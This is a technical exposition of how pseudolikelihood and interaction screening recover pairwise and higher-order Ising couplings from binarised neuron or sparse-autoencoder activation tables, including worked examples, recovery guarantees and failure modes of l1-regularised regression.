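# Recovering Higher-Order Dependencies Among Neurons and Learned Features with Pseudolikelihood and Interaction Screening

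## Background: activation samples, Ising models and higher-order couplings

Pseudolikelihood and interaction screening are two statistical methods for inferring which on/off variables depend on one another directly, using only a record of their joint states. For a trained neural network, the variables are units, which may be neurons or learned features, and the record is a table with n rows and p columns. Each row, called an activation sample, corresponds to one input, such as a token of text, and each column corresponds to one unit. An entry is +1 if the unit was active on that input and −1 if it was not. Units depend on each other directly if they still carry information about each other once the states of all the other units are known.

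A neuron in an artificial network computes a number from its inputs. If the network replaces negative values with zero, a neuron is "active" when its value is above zero. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers also train sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks that approximate a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) writes the encoding step as f = σ(Wx + b), where x is the activation vector and σ is a nonlinearity. A second matrix turns f back into an approximation of x, and training penalises both the approximation error and the non-zero entries of f. Each entry of f is one feature, and nearly all of them are zero on any given input. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*,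 turn features into units by setting s = +1 when the feature's value is above zero and s = −1 otherwise, which discards how strongly the feature fired. The network is usually deterministic, so the randomness in the table comes from the choice of inputs.

### The Ising model

The basic model comes from the physics of magnets, where the variables are tiny magnets pointing up or down. Write s = (s₁, …, sₚ) for the joint state of all units. The Ising model gives it the probability

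p(s) = (1/Z) exp( Σᵢ hᵢsᵢ + Σᵢ<ⱼ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ ).

The field hᵢ sets how often unit i is active when the others are held fixed. A positive coupling Jᵢⱼ raises the probability of states in which i and j agree, and a negative one raises the probability of states in which they disagree. Dividing by Z, the sum of the exponential over all 2ᵖ joint states, makes the probabilities add up to one. Physicists traditionally start from the fields and couplings and calculate averages. *Inverse statistical problems* (Nguyen, Zecchina and Berg, 2017) reviews the inverse Ising problem, which is to find the fields and couplings from samples.

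What makes the model useful here is its conditional probabilities. Fix every unit except i. All terms that do not contain sᵢ cancel, which leaves

P(sᵢ = +1 | all other units) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2(hᵢ + Σⱼ Jᵢⱼsⱼ))).

Unit j appears in this formula only if Jᵢⱼ is not zero. Given the states of the units coupled to i, sᵢ is conditionally independent of the remaining units, meaning that their states add nothing to the prediction of sᵢ. The interaction graph represents this structure by joining two units when they share a coupling. The units joined to i are called the neighbours of i.

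A coupling describes the joint distribution of the units, not the connections between them. Nguyen and colleagues stress this for brain recordings, where the fitted couplings are symmetric but the synapses generally are not. The same is true of artificial networks such as the encoder above, which computes its features in parallel with no connections between them. Patterns in the inputs can still produce strong couplings between those features.

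### Correlation and direct dependence

Two units can be correlated without being coupled, and their correlation can exceed that of a coupled pair. Suppose units 1, 2 and 3 form a chain in which each neighbouring pair has a coupling of 1, with no other couplings and no fields. Given s₂, the averages of s₁ and s₃ are both s₂ tanh 1. The correlation between neighbours is therefore tanh 1, about 0.76, and the correlation between units 1 and 3 is tanh² 1, about 0.58, although they share no coupling. A separate pair of units joined only by a coupling of 0.5 has a correlation of tanh 0.5, about 0.46. Any correlation threshold low enough to detect this coupling would also wrongly connect units 1 and 3.

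Two directly coupled units can also have zero correlation. In the chain, adding a direct coupling of about −0.66 between units 1 and 3 cancels the influence that passes through unit 2, so their correlation is zero. In *Structure learning of antiferromagnetic Ising models*, Bresler, Gamarnik and Shah (2014) identify such cancellations as the reason methods that first discard weakly correlated pairs fail on models with negative couplings.

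Correlations and fitted couplings can be checked against known protein structures, because positions that touch in the folded molecule tend to change together across species. Nguyen and colleagues show that about half of the 20 most correlated pairs of positions in one region of the bacterial protein SigmaE were far apart in the known structure. Ranking pairs instead by couplings fitted in a many-state relative of the Ising model considerably reduced the share of false contacts.

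The case for couplings is similar for features of a language model. Bhalla and colleagues note that raw co-activation gives too much weight to features that fire on nearly everything, and that it doesn't distinguish features that jointly encode one thing from concepts that merely appear together in text. Fields account for the first effect. I think the second is harder for any observational method to handle. A coupling excludes correlation that passes through other units in the table, but two concepts that co-occur for a reason outside the table will still have a coupling between them.

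The standard way to fit the model is maximum likelihood, which picks the fields and couplings that make the observed table most probable. The log-likelihood has a single peak, and its slope with respect to Jᵢⱼ is the average of sᵢsⱼ in the data minus the average of sᵢsⱼ under the model. The model's average is a sum over all 2ᵖ joint states and must be recomputed at every step of the fit. The sum has about a million terms with 20 units and about 10³⁰ with 100 units. For an SAE with 32,768 features, a common size, the number of terms has 9,865 digits. *Interaction Screening* (Vuffray, Misra and colleagues, 2016) lists exceptions for which the calculation is tractable, including graphs without cycles and planar Ising models without fields.

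Pseudolikelihood avoids computing Z by predicting each unit from the others, and interaction screening avoids it by reweighting the samples. Both use whole rows of the table, whereas the likelihood depends only on the averages of single units and pairs. The extra information matters because, as Vuffray and colleagues point out, recovering the graph from the correlation matrix alone is computationally intractable in general.

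### Higher-order couplings

Nothing restricts dependence to pairs. The general model adds a term for every group of units:

log p(s) = constant + Σᵢ hᵢsᵢ + Σᵢ<ⱼ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σᵢ<ⱼ<ₖ Kᵢⱼₖsᵢsⱼsₖ + …

The order of a coupling is the number of units in its product, and a higher-order coupling has order three or more. If every joint state has non-zero probability, exactly one set of coefficients reproduces the distribution. *Higher-Order Interactions in Complex Systems* (Pérez-Reche, 2026) therefore defines the order of a distribution as the smallest k for which couplings of order k or less can reproduce it. The interaction graph now joins any two units that appear together in a coupling of any order.

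The cleanest example has three units and one triple coupling:

p(s) = (1/Z) exp(K s₁s₂s₃), with K = 0.5.

Bresler and colleagues call this kind of distribution a soft parity. For three units, Z = 4(eᴷ + e⁻ᴷ), which is about 9.02 here. The product s₁s₂s₃ is +1 when all three units are active or exactly one is. Each of these four states has probability 0.183, and each of the other four 0.067. For any two units, each of the four joint states combines one likely three-unit state with one unlikely one, so it has probability exactly 0.25. Every unit is therefore active half the time and every pair is independent, yet the mean of the triple product is tanh 0.5, about 0.46.

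A pairwise Ising model fitted to unlimited data from this distribution has zero fields and couplings. As K grows, the distribution approaches the logical function XOR, in which any two units determine the third. Schneidman, Still and colleagues calculate in *Network information and connected correlations* that the three units then share one bit of information, while each pair shares none. At K = 0.5, the three units share only 0.16 bits. A pure triple interaction among three binary units always has this XOR-like form. *Information-theoretical analysis of the statistical dependencies among three variables* (2015) shows that changing the interaction while keeping the pair statistics fixed only adds or removes an XOR-like component.

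A non-zero triple correlation can arise without a triple coupling. In the earlier chain with two couplings of 1, giving the middle unit a field of −1 makes it active in about 12% of samples. The mean of s₁s₂s₃ is then −tanh³ 1, or about −0.44, which is nearly as large in magnitude as in the parity example, although the model has no triple coupling. Subtracting each unit's mean before multiplying does not remove the correlation, because the average is then about 0.37. Nguyen and colleagues describe a similar result with real data, in which a pairwise model of antibody sequences predicted non-trivial three-way correlations close to the observed ones.

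Information measures can mislead in the same way. In *Disentangling high-order mechanisms and high-order behaviours in complex systems*, Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2022) consider three binary units with a negative coupling between each pair. Each coupling favours opposite values, but at least one pair must agree. The total dependence among the three units exceeds the sum of the three pairwise dependences, even though the model has only pairwise couplings. With very strong couplings, the total approaches 0.42 bits and the sum approaches 0.25 bits. The interaction graph is a triangle for both this model and the parity example, so telling them apart requires the couplings themselves.

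The analyst's choice of which units to include in the table also affects which couplings appear. Schneidman and colleagues show that an unrecorded unit can create a three-way interaction among the recorded ones. Suppose a hidden unit with a field of 1 has a coupling of 1 to each of three observed units, which have no couplings to each other. Summing over the hidden unit's two states gives the observed units a triple coupling of about −0.25 and new pairwise couplings. The triple coupling correctly describes the observed units, but it would vanish if the table included the hidden unit.

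The other choice is how to code the inactive state, which some authors write as 0 instead of −1. In a purely pairwise model, this change rescales the couplings and shifts the fields but leaves the graph the same. With a triple coupling, it also changes the pairwise terms. In the parity example, every pair acquires a pairwise coefficient of −2 in 0/1 coding. The coding can therefore change whether a given pair has a pairwise coupling, but it does not change the order of the distribution.

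### Positivity

The uniqueness of the couplings and the Hammersley–Clifford theorem both depend on positivity, the condition that every joint state has non-zero probability. The theorem states that a positive distribution has the conditional independences of a graph exactly when its probability is a product of functions, each involving only units that are all joined to one another. A triple coupling can therefore be non-zero only if its three units form a triangle in the graph. *Learning Graphical Models Using Multiplicative Weights* (Klivans and Meka, 2017) bases its higher-order model on this result.

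Without positivity, different couplings can describe the same data. Pérez-Reche gives the example of three units constrained so that s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 1. Two units are then always active and one is inactive, so the triple product is always −1. A triple coupling of any size leaves the distribution unchanged, so no number of samples can determine it. An SAE that allows at most k active features per input imposes a related constraint, since states with more than k never occur.

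Exact logical relations cause a similar ambiguity. Let unit 3 be the XOR of units 1 and 2, and let unit 4 be the XOR of units 2 and 3. Unit 4 then always equals unit 1, so an infinitely strong pairwise coupling between units 1 and 4 can replace the triple coupling among units 2, 3 and 4. *On the sufficiency of pairwise interactions in maximum entropy models* (2015) uses networks of such gates to show how a system built from triple interactions can look pairwise.

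Even when the true distribution gives every configuration positive probability, some configurations may be missing from a finite table of samples. Nguyen and colleagues observe that if a unit is active in every sample, the maximum-likelihood estimate of its field is infinite. The usual remedy is to penalize large parameters.

### Width, degree and sample complexity

The proofs for both methods use a few numbers to describe how hard a model is to learn. A unit's degree is its number of neighbours, and d is the largest degree in the graph. The minimum strength α is the smallest absolute value among the non-zero couplings; a weaker coupling is harder to distinguish from noise. The width γ is the largest total influence on any one unit, where the total is the sum of the absolute values of the unit's field and of all couplings that contain it. In the parity example, the degree is 2 and both α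 and γ are 0.5. The chain with a field of −1 on its middle unit also has degree 2, but its minimum strength is 1 and its width is 3.

Width matters because it limits how predictable a unit can be. Klivans and Meka use the fact that in an Ising model of width γ, each unit takes either of its two states with probability at least ½e⁻²ᵞ, whatever the other units' states. This lower bound is about 7% for γ = 1, 0.12% for γ = 3 and 0.002% for γ = 5. When a unit's state is nearly certain given the others, very few samples show how it responds to a particular neighbour.

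Structure recovery means finding exactly which couplings are non-zero. Estimates of the couplings' values can all have small errors and still give the wrong structure, unless a threshold removes the small spurious couplings. Sample complexity is the number of samples a method needs to succeed with a stated high probability, such as 95%. Vuffray and colleagues aim for a number that grows only with the logarithm of p, the number of units, so that squaring p doubles the samples needed. Their definition assumes that the samples are independent draws from one fixed distribution, but neighbouring tokens of the same text are not independent.

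## Pseudolikelihood: predicting each unit from the others

In the conditional probability from the previous section, Z has cancelled and the log-odds that unit i is active are 2mᵢ, where

mᵢ = hᵢ + Σⱼ Jᵢⱼsⱼ

is the net influence on unit i. These log-odds are linear in the states of the other units. Logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, assumes exactly this form. Regressing one column of the table on all the others thus estimates twice that unit's field and couplings, and the sum over 2ᵖ states never arises.

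### The objective and its gradient

Daskalakis, Kandiros and Yao (2025), in *Estimating Ising Models in Total Variation Distance*, trace pseudolikelihood to a 1974 paper by the statistician Julian Besag. The idea is to replace the joint probability by the product of each unit's probability given all the others. The logarithm of this product, averaged over the samples, is a sum of one term per unit:

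Lᵢ = average of [ sᵢmᵢ − log(2 cosh mᵢ) ].

The slope of this term with respect to one coupling is

∂Lᵢ/∂Jᵢⱼ = average of sⱼ(sᵢ − tanh mᵢ).

Here tanh mᵢ is the average value of sᵢ that the model predicts from the other units. At the best fit, the errors in predicting unit i are uncorrelated with the state of every other unit.

The three-unit chain from the previous section shows how pseudolikelihood separates coupling from correlation. Units 1 and 3 have a correlation of tanh² 1 but no coupling. At the true parameters, the model predicts s₁ as tanh(s₂), which equals s₂ tanh 1. The averages of s₃s₁ and s₃s₂ tanh 1 are both tanh² 1. The slope for the coupling between units 1 and 3 is the difference between these averages. Since that difference is zero, the fit leaves the coupling at zero.

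The same argument works for any Ising model. At the true parameters, the average of sᵢ given the other units is tanh mᵢ, so with unlimited data every slope of Lᵢ is zero there. Each Lᵢ is concave, so a point with zero slopes is a maximum. Positivity makes the maximum unique, because two different sets of parameters give different values of mᵢ in some joint state, and every joint state has positive probability. The estimate therefore converges to the true parameters as the number of samples grows.

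This holds only if the pairwise model is right. Bae, Bocchi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and Testing Inverse Statistical Problems For Interacting Systems Undergoing Phase Transition*, warn that inference can return plausible-looking parameters for the wrong theory. For instance, the regressions miss the triple coupling in the parity example unless the analyst adds products of units as predictors. A later section covers the drawbacks of adding them.

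Computing all the slopes once takes on the order of np² multiplications. For p = 32,768 features and n = 1 million samples, this is about 10¹⁵ multiplications, which a modern GPU can do in less than a minute.

### The algorithm

With a finite table, plain logistic regression gives almost every pair a small non-zero coupling. To address this, Ravikumar, Wainwright and Lafferty (2010) subtract a penalty, λ Σⱼ|Jᵢⱼ|, from each Lᵢ before maximising it in *High-dimensional Ising model selection using ℓ1-regularized logistic regression*. This ℓ1 penalty keeps a coupling at exactly zero unless the slope of Lᵢ with respect to that coupling, taken at zero, exceeds λ in absolute value. The units with non-zero couplings are the estimated neighbours of unit i.

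Lokhov, Vuffray and colleagues (2016), in *Optimal structure and parameter learning of Ising models*, turn these regressions into a full procedure:

1. Fit one penalised regression per unit. The regressions are independent and can run in parallel.
2. Average the two estimates of each coupling, one from the regression for unit i and one from the regression for unit j.
3. Set couplings below a threshold to zero. Given enough samples, a histogram of the estimates shows a gap between a cluster near zero and the real couplings, and the threshold goes in the gap.
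4. Refit without the penalty, using only the couplings that remain. This removes the shrinkage that the penalty causes, and each unit now has at most d + 1 parameters instead of p.

A stricter alternative to the second step is the "AND rule", which keeps a coupling only if both regressions make it non-zero.

A small penalty λ leaves noise in the estimates, while a large one pulls real couplings towards zero. Lokhov and colleagues recommend λ = 0.2 √(log(p²/ε)/n) for a failure probability of ε. With 32,768 units, a million samples and ε = 0.05, this gives λ ≈ 0.001. They tuned the factor 0.2 on synthetic lattices and random graphs, and whether it carries over to tables this large is uncertain.

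They also describe a form of cross-validation for users with plenty of data. It splits the samples into, for example, ten parts, recovers a graph from each and checks whether the ten graphs agree on every pair. A very large λ passes this check trivially because all ten graphs are empty, so they suggest taking the smallest range of λ that gives full agreement. Each part must be large enough to recover the graph on its own, so the method needs ten times as much data.

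The same paper also tests penalised pseudolikelihood on data from a D-Wave quantum annealer, a chip whose wiring is known and whose output roughly follows an Ising distribution. From 500,000 samples of 62 units, the method recovered the wiring with one false edge and one missing edge. No threshold would have made the result perfect.

### The first guarantee, and its conditions

Ravikumar and colleagues proved that the l1 method recovers the graph of an Ising model without fields if two conditions hold. Both concern a matrix Q, defined separately for each unit i. Its entry for units j and k is a weighted correlation, the average of sⱼsₖ sech² mᵢ. The weight sech² mᵢ is 1 for samples in which unit i was equally likely to take either state, and it falls to about 0.01 when mᵢ = 3.

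The dependency condition requires that the neighbours of unit i are not close to redundant. The smallest eigenvalue of the part of Q that covers the neighbours must be at least some constant C > 0. The ordinary correlation matrix must also have a bounded largest eigenvalue. The incoherence condition limits how strongly a non-neighbour can be related to the neighbours. When a non-neighbour's state is predicted from the neighbours' states by least squares, with the same weights, the absolute values of the coefficients must add up to at most 1 − a, for some a > 0.

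Suppose both conditions hold, n exceeds a constant times d³ log p, and λ is at least (16(2 − a)/a) √(log p / n). Then, with high probability, every regression excludes all non-neighbours and finds, with the right sign, every neighbour whose coupling is at least (10/C) √d λ in absolute value. At the smallest allowed λ, this threshold is proportional to √(d log p / n), so halving it takes four times as much data.

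The logarithmic dependence on p makes the result attractive for large p, but the constant factor can be large. If the sample version of Q satisfies the conditions directly, a constant times d² log p samples suffice, and the proof gives that constant explicitly. It is at least 10,000 and grows as 1/C⁴. Strong couplings make the weights sech² mᵢ small, which makes C small, so the constant, and with it the required number of samples, rises steeply with coupling strength.

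### Where the l1 method fails

Incoherence matters because the penalty shrinks the true couplings, which leaves part of unit i's behaviour unexplained, and that part correlates with anything that resembles the neighbours. If all the true couplings are positive, the slope for a non-neighbour is, to first order, λ times the sum of its least-squares coefficients. When that sum exceeds 1, the slope exceeds λ and a false edge appears. More data does not help, because the slope and its limit are both proportional to λ.

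Regularized regression can return a false coupling in a network of only five units. Let units 1 and 2 each have a coupling of 1 to units 3, 4 and 5, with no other couplings and no fields. Units 1 and 2 are not coupled, but their correlation is 0.96, slightly higher than the 0.95 between unit 1 and its true neighbours. When unit 1 is the target, the coefficients for unit 2 add up to ¾(tanh 3 + tanh 1) ≈ 1.32, which violates incoherence. With unlimited data and λ = 0.001, the regression for unit 1 returns about 0.97 for each true coupling and about 0.02 for the false one. If the couplings are weaker than about 0.475, the same graph satisfies incoherence and the false coupling does not appear.

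Bento and Montanari proved that such failures are common in *Which graphical models are difficult to learn?* (2009, cited in some later papers as Montanari and Pereira). They consider graphs in which every coupling has the same positive strength θ and no unit has more than d neighbours. If θ is below a certain constant divided by d, the l1 method succeeds on all of these graphs. If θ is above a larger constant divided by d, it fails on some of them with high probability, regardless of the number of samples.

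The negative result covers every "reasonable" penalty, meaning one that shrinks to zero as n grows and succeeds more often than not on a star, where one central unit is coupled to d others. When p is large and θ is above the threshold, a random graph in which all units have the same degree is almost certainly one of the bad graphs.

The l1 method fails because of long-range correlation. When couplings are weak, the correlation between two units falls quickly with their distance in the graph. Above a critical coupling strength, units far apart remain correlated, as in a magnet that has settled into one overall direction. On a square lattice with equal couplings, the critical strength is about 0.44. The l1 method's failure threshold is usually near the critical strength, but not exactly at it.

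In simulations on random graphs with 50 units, each connected to four others, the predicted failure threshold was θ ≈ 0.42. Small samples were enough below this threshold, but even 10,000 were too few above it. Ravikumar and colleagues had not seen this failure in their experiments because they used only trees or weak couplings.

Bento and Montanari also analysed a much cruder method that connects every pair whose correlation exceeds a cutoff. It too works on all graphs when the coupling strength is below a constant divided by d, and fails on some graphs when the coupling strength is above another constant divided by d. By this worst-case standard, l1 regression can handle couplings at most a constant factor stronger than thresholding correlations can. The abstract of the 2009 paper concludes that low-complexity algorithms "systematically fail" when long-range correlations develop. A longer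 version, *On the trade-off between complexity and correlation decay in structural learning algorithms* (2011), softens this to "often fail".

### Removing the incoherence condition

The five-unit example also suggests that thresholding the estimated couplings can remove false edges. The false coupling is about 0.02 and the true ones are about 0.97, so any threshold between them gives the right graph. The method that Bento and Montanari analysed instead counts every positive estimate as an edge, however small.

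Lokhov and colleagues proved that thresholding works in general. Their theorem, which they derive for models without fields, bounds the error in the couplings of each unit by

(a polynomial in d) × e^(4γ) √(log(p²/ε)/n),

with no incoherence condition. If this error is below α/2, half the minimum strength, then setting every coupling smaller than α/2 to zero leaves exactly the right graph. The number of samples this takes grows as e^(8γ) log(p)/α².

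The proof compares the slope and curvature of the objective at the true couplings. The slopes there are nonzero only because of sampling noise, which is about √(log(p²/ε)/n). If the objective curves strongly, a small slope means the maximum is close to the true couplings. The curvature is at least e^(−2γ) times the smallest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix, and that eigenvalue is at least of order e^(−2γ). Dividing the noise by the curvature gives the factor e^(4γ), and squaring this factor gives e^(8γ).

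When n is smaller than p, the sample correlation matrix has many zero eigenvalues, and the objective is flat along the corresponding eigenvectors. The argument still holds because the l1 penalty restricts the possible errors to nearly sparse directions, in which the curvature stays positive.

Earlier experiments found that pseudolikelihood failed at strong couplings even with thresholding. Lokhov and colleagues attribute this to those experiments keeping the number of samples, n, fixed as the couplings got stronger, although the number needed grows exponentially with coupling strength. When they increased n accordingly, pseudolikelihood with thresholding recovered the graph in every type of model they tried. In the hardest of these, a lattice of positive couplings with one weak negative coupling, the required n grew as about e^(5.2γ), compared with e^(8γ) in the proven bound. For γ = 3, these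 factors are 6 million and 26 billion. The bound is therefore pessimistic, but the required n does grow exponentially. Their proof gives interaction screening a smaller exponent, which the next section discusses.

Wu, Sanghavi and Dimakis (2018), in *Sparse Logistic Regression Learns All Discrete Pairwise Graphical Models*, replace the penalty with a constraint. For Ising models, the regression maximises the same objective, but the sum of the parameters' absolute values cannot exceed a bound set by the width. Their proof first shows that a fit which predicts well on the sample predicts nearly as well on new data. This approach does not need the incoherence assumption, and a version of the constraint extends the result to variables with more than two states.

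### Why bounded width is enough

A model can predict each unit well and still have inaccurate couplings. If unit j always copied unit k, for example, moving weight from one to the other would leave every prediction unchanged. The bound from the previous section rules this out. Because mᵢ always lies between −γ and γ, a unit takes each of its two states with probability at least ½e^(−2γ) whatever the other units do, so no unit can always copy another, or even come close if γ is small.

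Klivans and Meka turn this bound into a statement about couplings. Let Ĵᵢⱼ be the estimate of Jᵢⱼ. When two joint states differ only in unit j, the gap between the true and estimated mᵢ changes by 2(Jᵢⱼ − Ĵᵢⱼ) from one to the other, so in at least one of them the gap must be at least |Jᵢⱼ − Ĵᵢⱼ|. Unit j takes its value in that state with probability at least ½e^(−2γ), so an error in the coupling produces an error at least as large in mᵢ with at least that probability.

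The bound on the width is used a second time to keep mᵢ out of the flat parts of the logistic curve, where errors in mᵢ would barely change the predicted probability. The error in any coupling is then at most of order e^(2γ) √(E/δ), where E is the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities and δ = ½e^(−2γ). Because the argument fixes the other units at arbitrary values, long-range correlation, which makes the unthresholded l1 method fail, does not weaken this guarantee beyond what the width already accounts for.

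Klivans and Meka apply this to an online algorithm, the Sparsitron, which processes one sample at a time. For each unit i it keeps two positive weights per other unit j, one for a positive coupling and one for a negative coupling, all equal at the start. Each new sample triggers three steps:

1. Compute each estimated coupling as γ times the difference between its two weights, divided by the sum of all the weights for unit i.
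2. Predict unit i from the rest of the sample and record the error.
3. Multiply each weight by a factor slightly above or below 1, depending on whether a coupling of that sign would have made the error smaller or larger.

The weights of non-neighbours decay quickly. The version with a proof then uses a second batch of samples to select the best intermediate estimate. The user must supply only an upper bound on the width. Each sample takes about p² operations.

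After thresholding at α/2, the Sparsitron recovers the graph from about exp(O(γ)) log(p)/α⁴ samples, where O(γ) stands for a constant multiple of γ. The degree does not appear in this bound, so a unit may have any number of neighbours as long as their total strength is bounded. However, the bound grows as 1/α⁴, while that of Lokhov and colleagues grows as 1/α². For α = 0.1, these factors are 10,000 and 100. The 1/α⁴ arises because estimating couplings to within α/2 requires a squared prediction error of order α², and the number of samples needed grows as the inverse square of that error.

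Width is a pessimistic measure when a unit has many weak couplings, because it adds up their absolute values even though the couplings would rarely all push in the same direction. For models without fields, *A Unified Approach to Learning Ising Models* (2023) replaces width with bounds on the sum of squared couplings of each unit and on the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix. Under these bounds, the constrained regression of Wu and colleagues still estimates the couplings to within ε, but the number of samples now grows as p/ε⁴, up to logarithmic factors. For 32,768 features and ε = 0.1, that is over 300 million samples before constants. The paper also proves that the regression works on samples from a wide class of local Markov chains, random processes whose successive states depend on one another, so the samples need not be independent. However, nothing suggests that successive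 tokens of a text behave like such a chain.

### Learning the whole distribution

A model with the correct graph but slightly wrong couplings can still give wrong probabilities for events that involve many units at once. Daskalakis and colleagues therefore measure error by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the true and fitted models assign to the same event. Even an exhaustive search over all Ising models needs about p²/ε² samples to reach a distance of ε, far more than log p, because small errors in about p²/2 couplings add up.

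They show that ordinary pseudolikelihood, fitted to all units jointly with Jᵢⱼ = Jⱼᵢ, reaches this limit up to smaller factors if the largest and smallest eigenvalues of the coupling matrix differ by less than 1. The best earlier bound for such models was p³/ε⁴. This class includes models whose width grows with p, such as those with many weak couplings of random sign.

For models of bounded width, the requirement is p⁴/ε², compared with the best earlier bound of p⁸/ε⁴. It falls to p³/ε² under a regularity condition, roughly that small changes to the couplings do not greatly change the correlations. This condition is expected to hold away from critical points.

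These are large improvements, but learning the full distribution over a whole dictionary of features still requires too many samples. Even the optimal p²/ε² is about 10¹¹ samples when p = 32,768 and ε = 0.1, compared with a million for 100 units. For large tables, the realistic goal is to recover the graph and the approximate couplings, not the full distribution.

### Borrowing samples from related datasets

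When one dataset is too small, similar datasets may help. *Transfer Learning in High-dimensional Ising Models* (Kim and Park, 2026) first fits an l1-penalised regression for each unit on the pooled data, then corrects the estimated couplings with a second regression on the target dataset alone. The second regression has an l1 penalty on the corrections, so that few couplings change, and another penalty on the corrected couplings that levels off for large values. Because this other penalty does not shrink strong couplings, the proof of graph recovery does not need incoherence, though it still assumes that the true couplings are strong enough, that the datasets are similar enough, and that the fit meets several technical conditions.

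Pseudolikelihood can also be used to choose which datasets to pool. The method fits the model with and without each candidate dataset, and keeps the candidate if including it does not make predictions of held-out target samples noticeably worse.

Kim and Park tested this on simulated tables with 200 units, 160 target samples and 12 auxiliary datasets of 300 samples each. The error fell as more of the auxiliary datasets resembled the target, and it stayed close to the error of a version in which the similar datasets were specified in advance. Pooling all the datasets could increase the error when some came from a different graph.

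On mutation records for 200 genes in cancer cell lines, the selective method predicted held-out mutations better than regression on the target cancer alone, across the cancer types tested. Pooling all the cancers was less reliable. The genes' true interaction graph is unknown, so this comparison measures only prediction. The true graph is also unknown for activation tables, and a model that predicts held-out units well may still have the wrong edges.

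## Interaction screening: cancelling a unit's couplings by reweighting

Interaction screening estimates the same fields and couplings as pseudolikelihood without predicting any unit. It weights each sample according to trial couplings for unit i, then adjusts those couplings until unit i is uncorrelated with every other unit in the weighted samples. Vuffray and colleagues introduced the method in 2016 to improve on Guy Bresler's 2015 algorithm, which works for arbitrary Ising models but needs a number of samples that grows doubly exponentially with the largest degree and the coupling strength.

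### The objective and its gradient

Let mᵢ = hᵢ + Σⱼ Jᵢⱼsⱼ again be the net influence on unit i, now computed from trial values of the field and couplings. The interaction screening objective for unit i is

Sᵢ = average of exp(−sᵢmᵢ),

and the method minimises it. A sample in which unit i takes the state that the trial values favour gets a weight below 1, and a sample with the opposite state gets a weight above 1. The slope of the objective with respect to one coupling is

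∂Sᵢ/∂Jᵢⱼ = −average of sᵢsⱼ exp(−sᵢmᵢ),

which is, up to its sign, a weighted correlation between units i and j.

With unlimited data, this slope is zero at the true parameters. To see why, write the probability of a joint state as (1/Z) exp(sᵢmᵢ + R), where R collects all the terms that do not contain sᵢ. The average of sᵢsⱼ exp(−sᵢmᵢ) is then

(1/Z) Σₛ sᵢsⱼ exp(−sᵢmᵢ) exp(sᵢmᵢ + R)

= (1/Z) Σₛ sᵢsⱼ exp(R)

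= (1/Z) × [sum of sⱼ exp(R) over the states of the other units] × [(+1) + (−1)]

= 0.

In the second line, the weight cancels every factor of the probability that involves unit i. Since R does not depend on sᵢ, the sum over the two values of sᵢ factors out and equals zero.

In the three-unit chain with couplings of 1, units 1 and 2 agree in 88% of samples. At the true coupling, each agreeing sample has weight e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37 and each disagreeing one has weight e ≈ 2.72. Both groups have the same total weight, about 0.32 times the number of samples in the table, so the weighted correlation between units 1 and 2 is zero. Units 1 and 3 have a correlation of 0.58 in the raw table and zero in the weighted one, so the coupling between them stays at zero.

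Equivalently, the weights turn the data into samples from a different Ising model, in which unit i's couplings are the true values minus the trial values. In the chain, where the true coupling is 1, a trial coupling of 0.5 leaves a coupling of 0.5, and a trial coupling of 1.5 leaves −0.5. In both cases the slope pushes the trial value back towards 1.

The objective is an average of exponentials of linear functions of the parameters, so it is convex and every local minimum is global. Positivity makes the minimum unique.

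### From the objective to a graph

With a finite table, Vuffray and colleagues add the ℓ1 penalty from penalised pseudolikelihood, λ Σⱼ|Jᵢⱼ|, and call the result the Regularized Interaction Screening Estimator (RISE). They then average the two estimates of each coupling and apply a threshold of α/2, as in the previous section. The threshold requires a value for the minimum strength α, but the fit requires no bound on the degree or the width.

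The penalty does not need such a bound because of a second cancellation. At the true parameters, the square of each term in the slope is exp(−2sᵢmᵢ). Multiplying this by the probability of the joint state gives (1/Z) exp(−sᵢmᵢ + R), which is the probability of the same state with unit i flipped. These probabilities sum to 1, so each term has a variance of exactly 1, and the noise in the slope is about 1/√n however strong the couplings are. A penalty a few times larger than this noise therefore works for both weakly and strongly coupled units.

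The terms can be very uneven even when their variance is 1. One sample can have a weight as large as e^γ, which is about 20 for γ = 3 and 148 for γ = 5. Vuffray and colleagues' bound on the noise therefore applies only when n exceeds about e^(2γ) log p, so that the table contains enough of the rare, heavily weighted samples.

A general-purpose convex solver takes up to about np³ operations per unit, or np⁴ for the whole graph. First-order methods, which use only slopes, took about np² in Vuffray and colleagues' experiments. For 32,768 features, the difference is a factor of a billion. Lokhov and colleagues recommend a method that alternates between two steps:

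1. Move all of unit i's parameters a short distance down the slope of the unpenalised objective.
2. Shrink every coupling towards zero by a fixed amount, and set it to zero if it would change sign.

They start with all parameters at zero, where Sᵢ = 1, and suggest that the solver reject any step that raises Sᵢ above 1, to keep the exponentials from growing too large.

### The guarantees

Vuffray and colleagues prove two theorems for models without fields. Let β be the largest absolute value of any coupling, so that the width is at most βd. The first theorem sets λ = 4√(ln(3p/ε)/n) and bounds the error for one unit, measured as the square root of the summed squared errors of its couplings. With probability at least 1 − ε, this error is at most

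2⁸ √d (d + 1) e^(3βd) √(ln(3p/ε)/n),

provided that n ≥ 2¹⁴ d²(d + 1)² e^(6βd) ln(3p²/ε).

The second theorem concerns structure recovery. With λ = 4√(ln(3p²/ε)/n) and the threshold at α/2, the method recovers the whole graph with probability at least 1 − ε if

n ≥ max(d/16, 1/α²) × 2¹⁸ d(d + 1)² e^(6βd) ln(3p³/ε).

The proof follows the same steps as the one for thresholded pseudolikelihood, but the weights reduce the curvature of the objective by a factor of at most e^(βd) instead of e^(2βd). The sample size proven to be sufficient therefore grows as e^(6γ) instead of e^(8γ).

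RISE loses this advantage when the model has fields. *Computationally sufficient statistics for Ising models* (Jayakumar, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) analyses interaction screening with fields and with a limit on the sum of absolute parameters instead of a penalty. The number of samples in its guarantee grows as e^(8γ)/α⁴, up to smaller factors. The guarantee covers only the couplings, and estimating the fields takes a second fit with the graph held fixed. Sparse-autoencoder features are rarely active, so they need large negative fields, and the e^(6γ) theorem does not apply to them.

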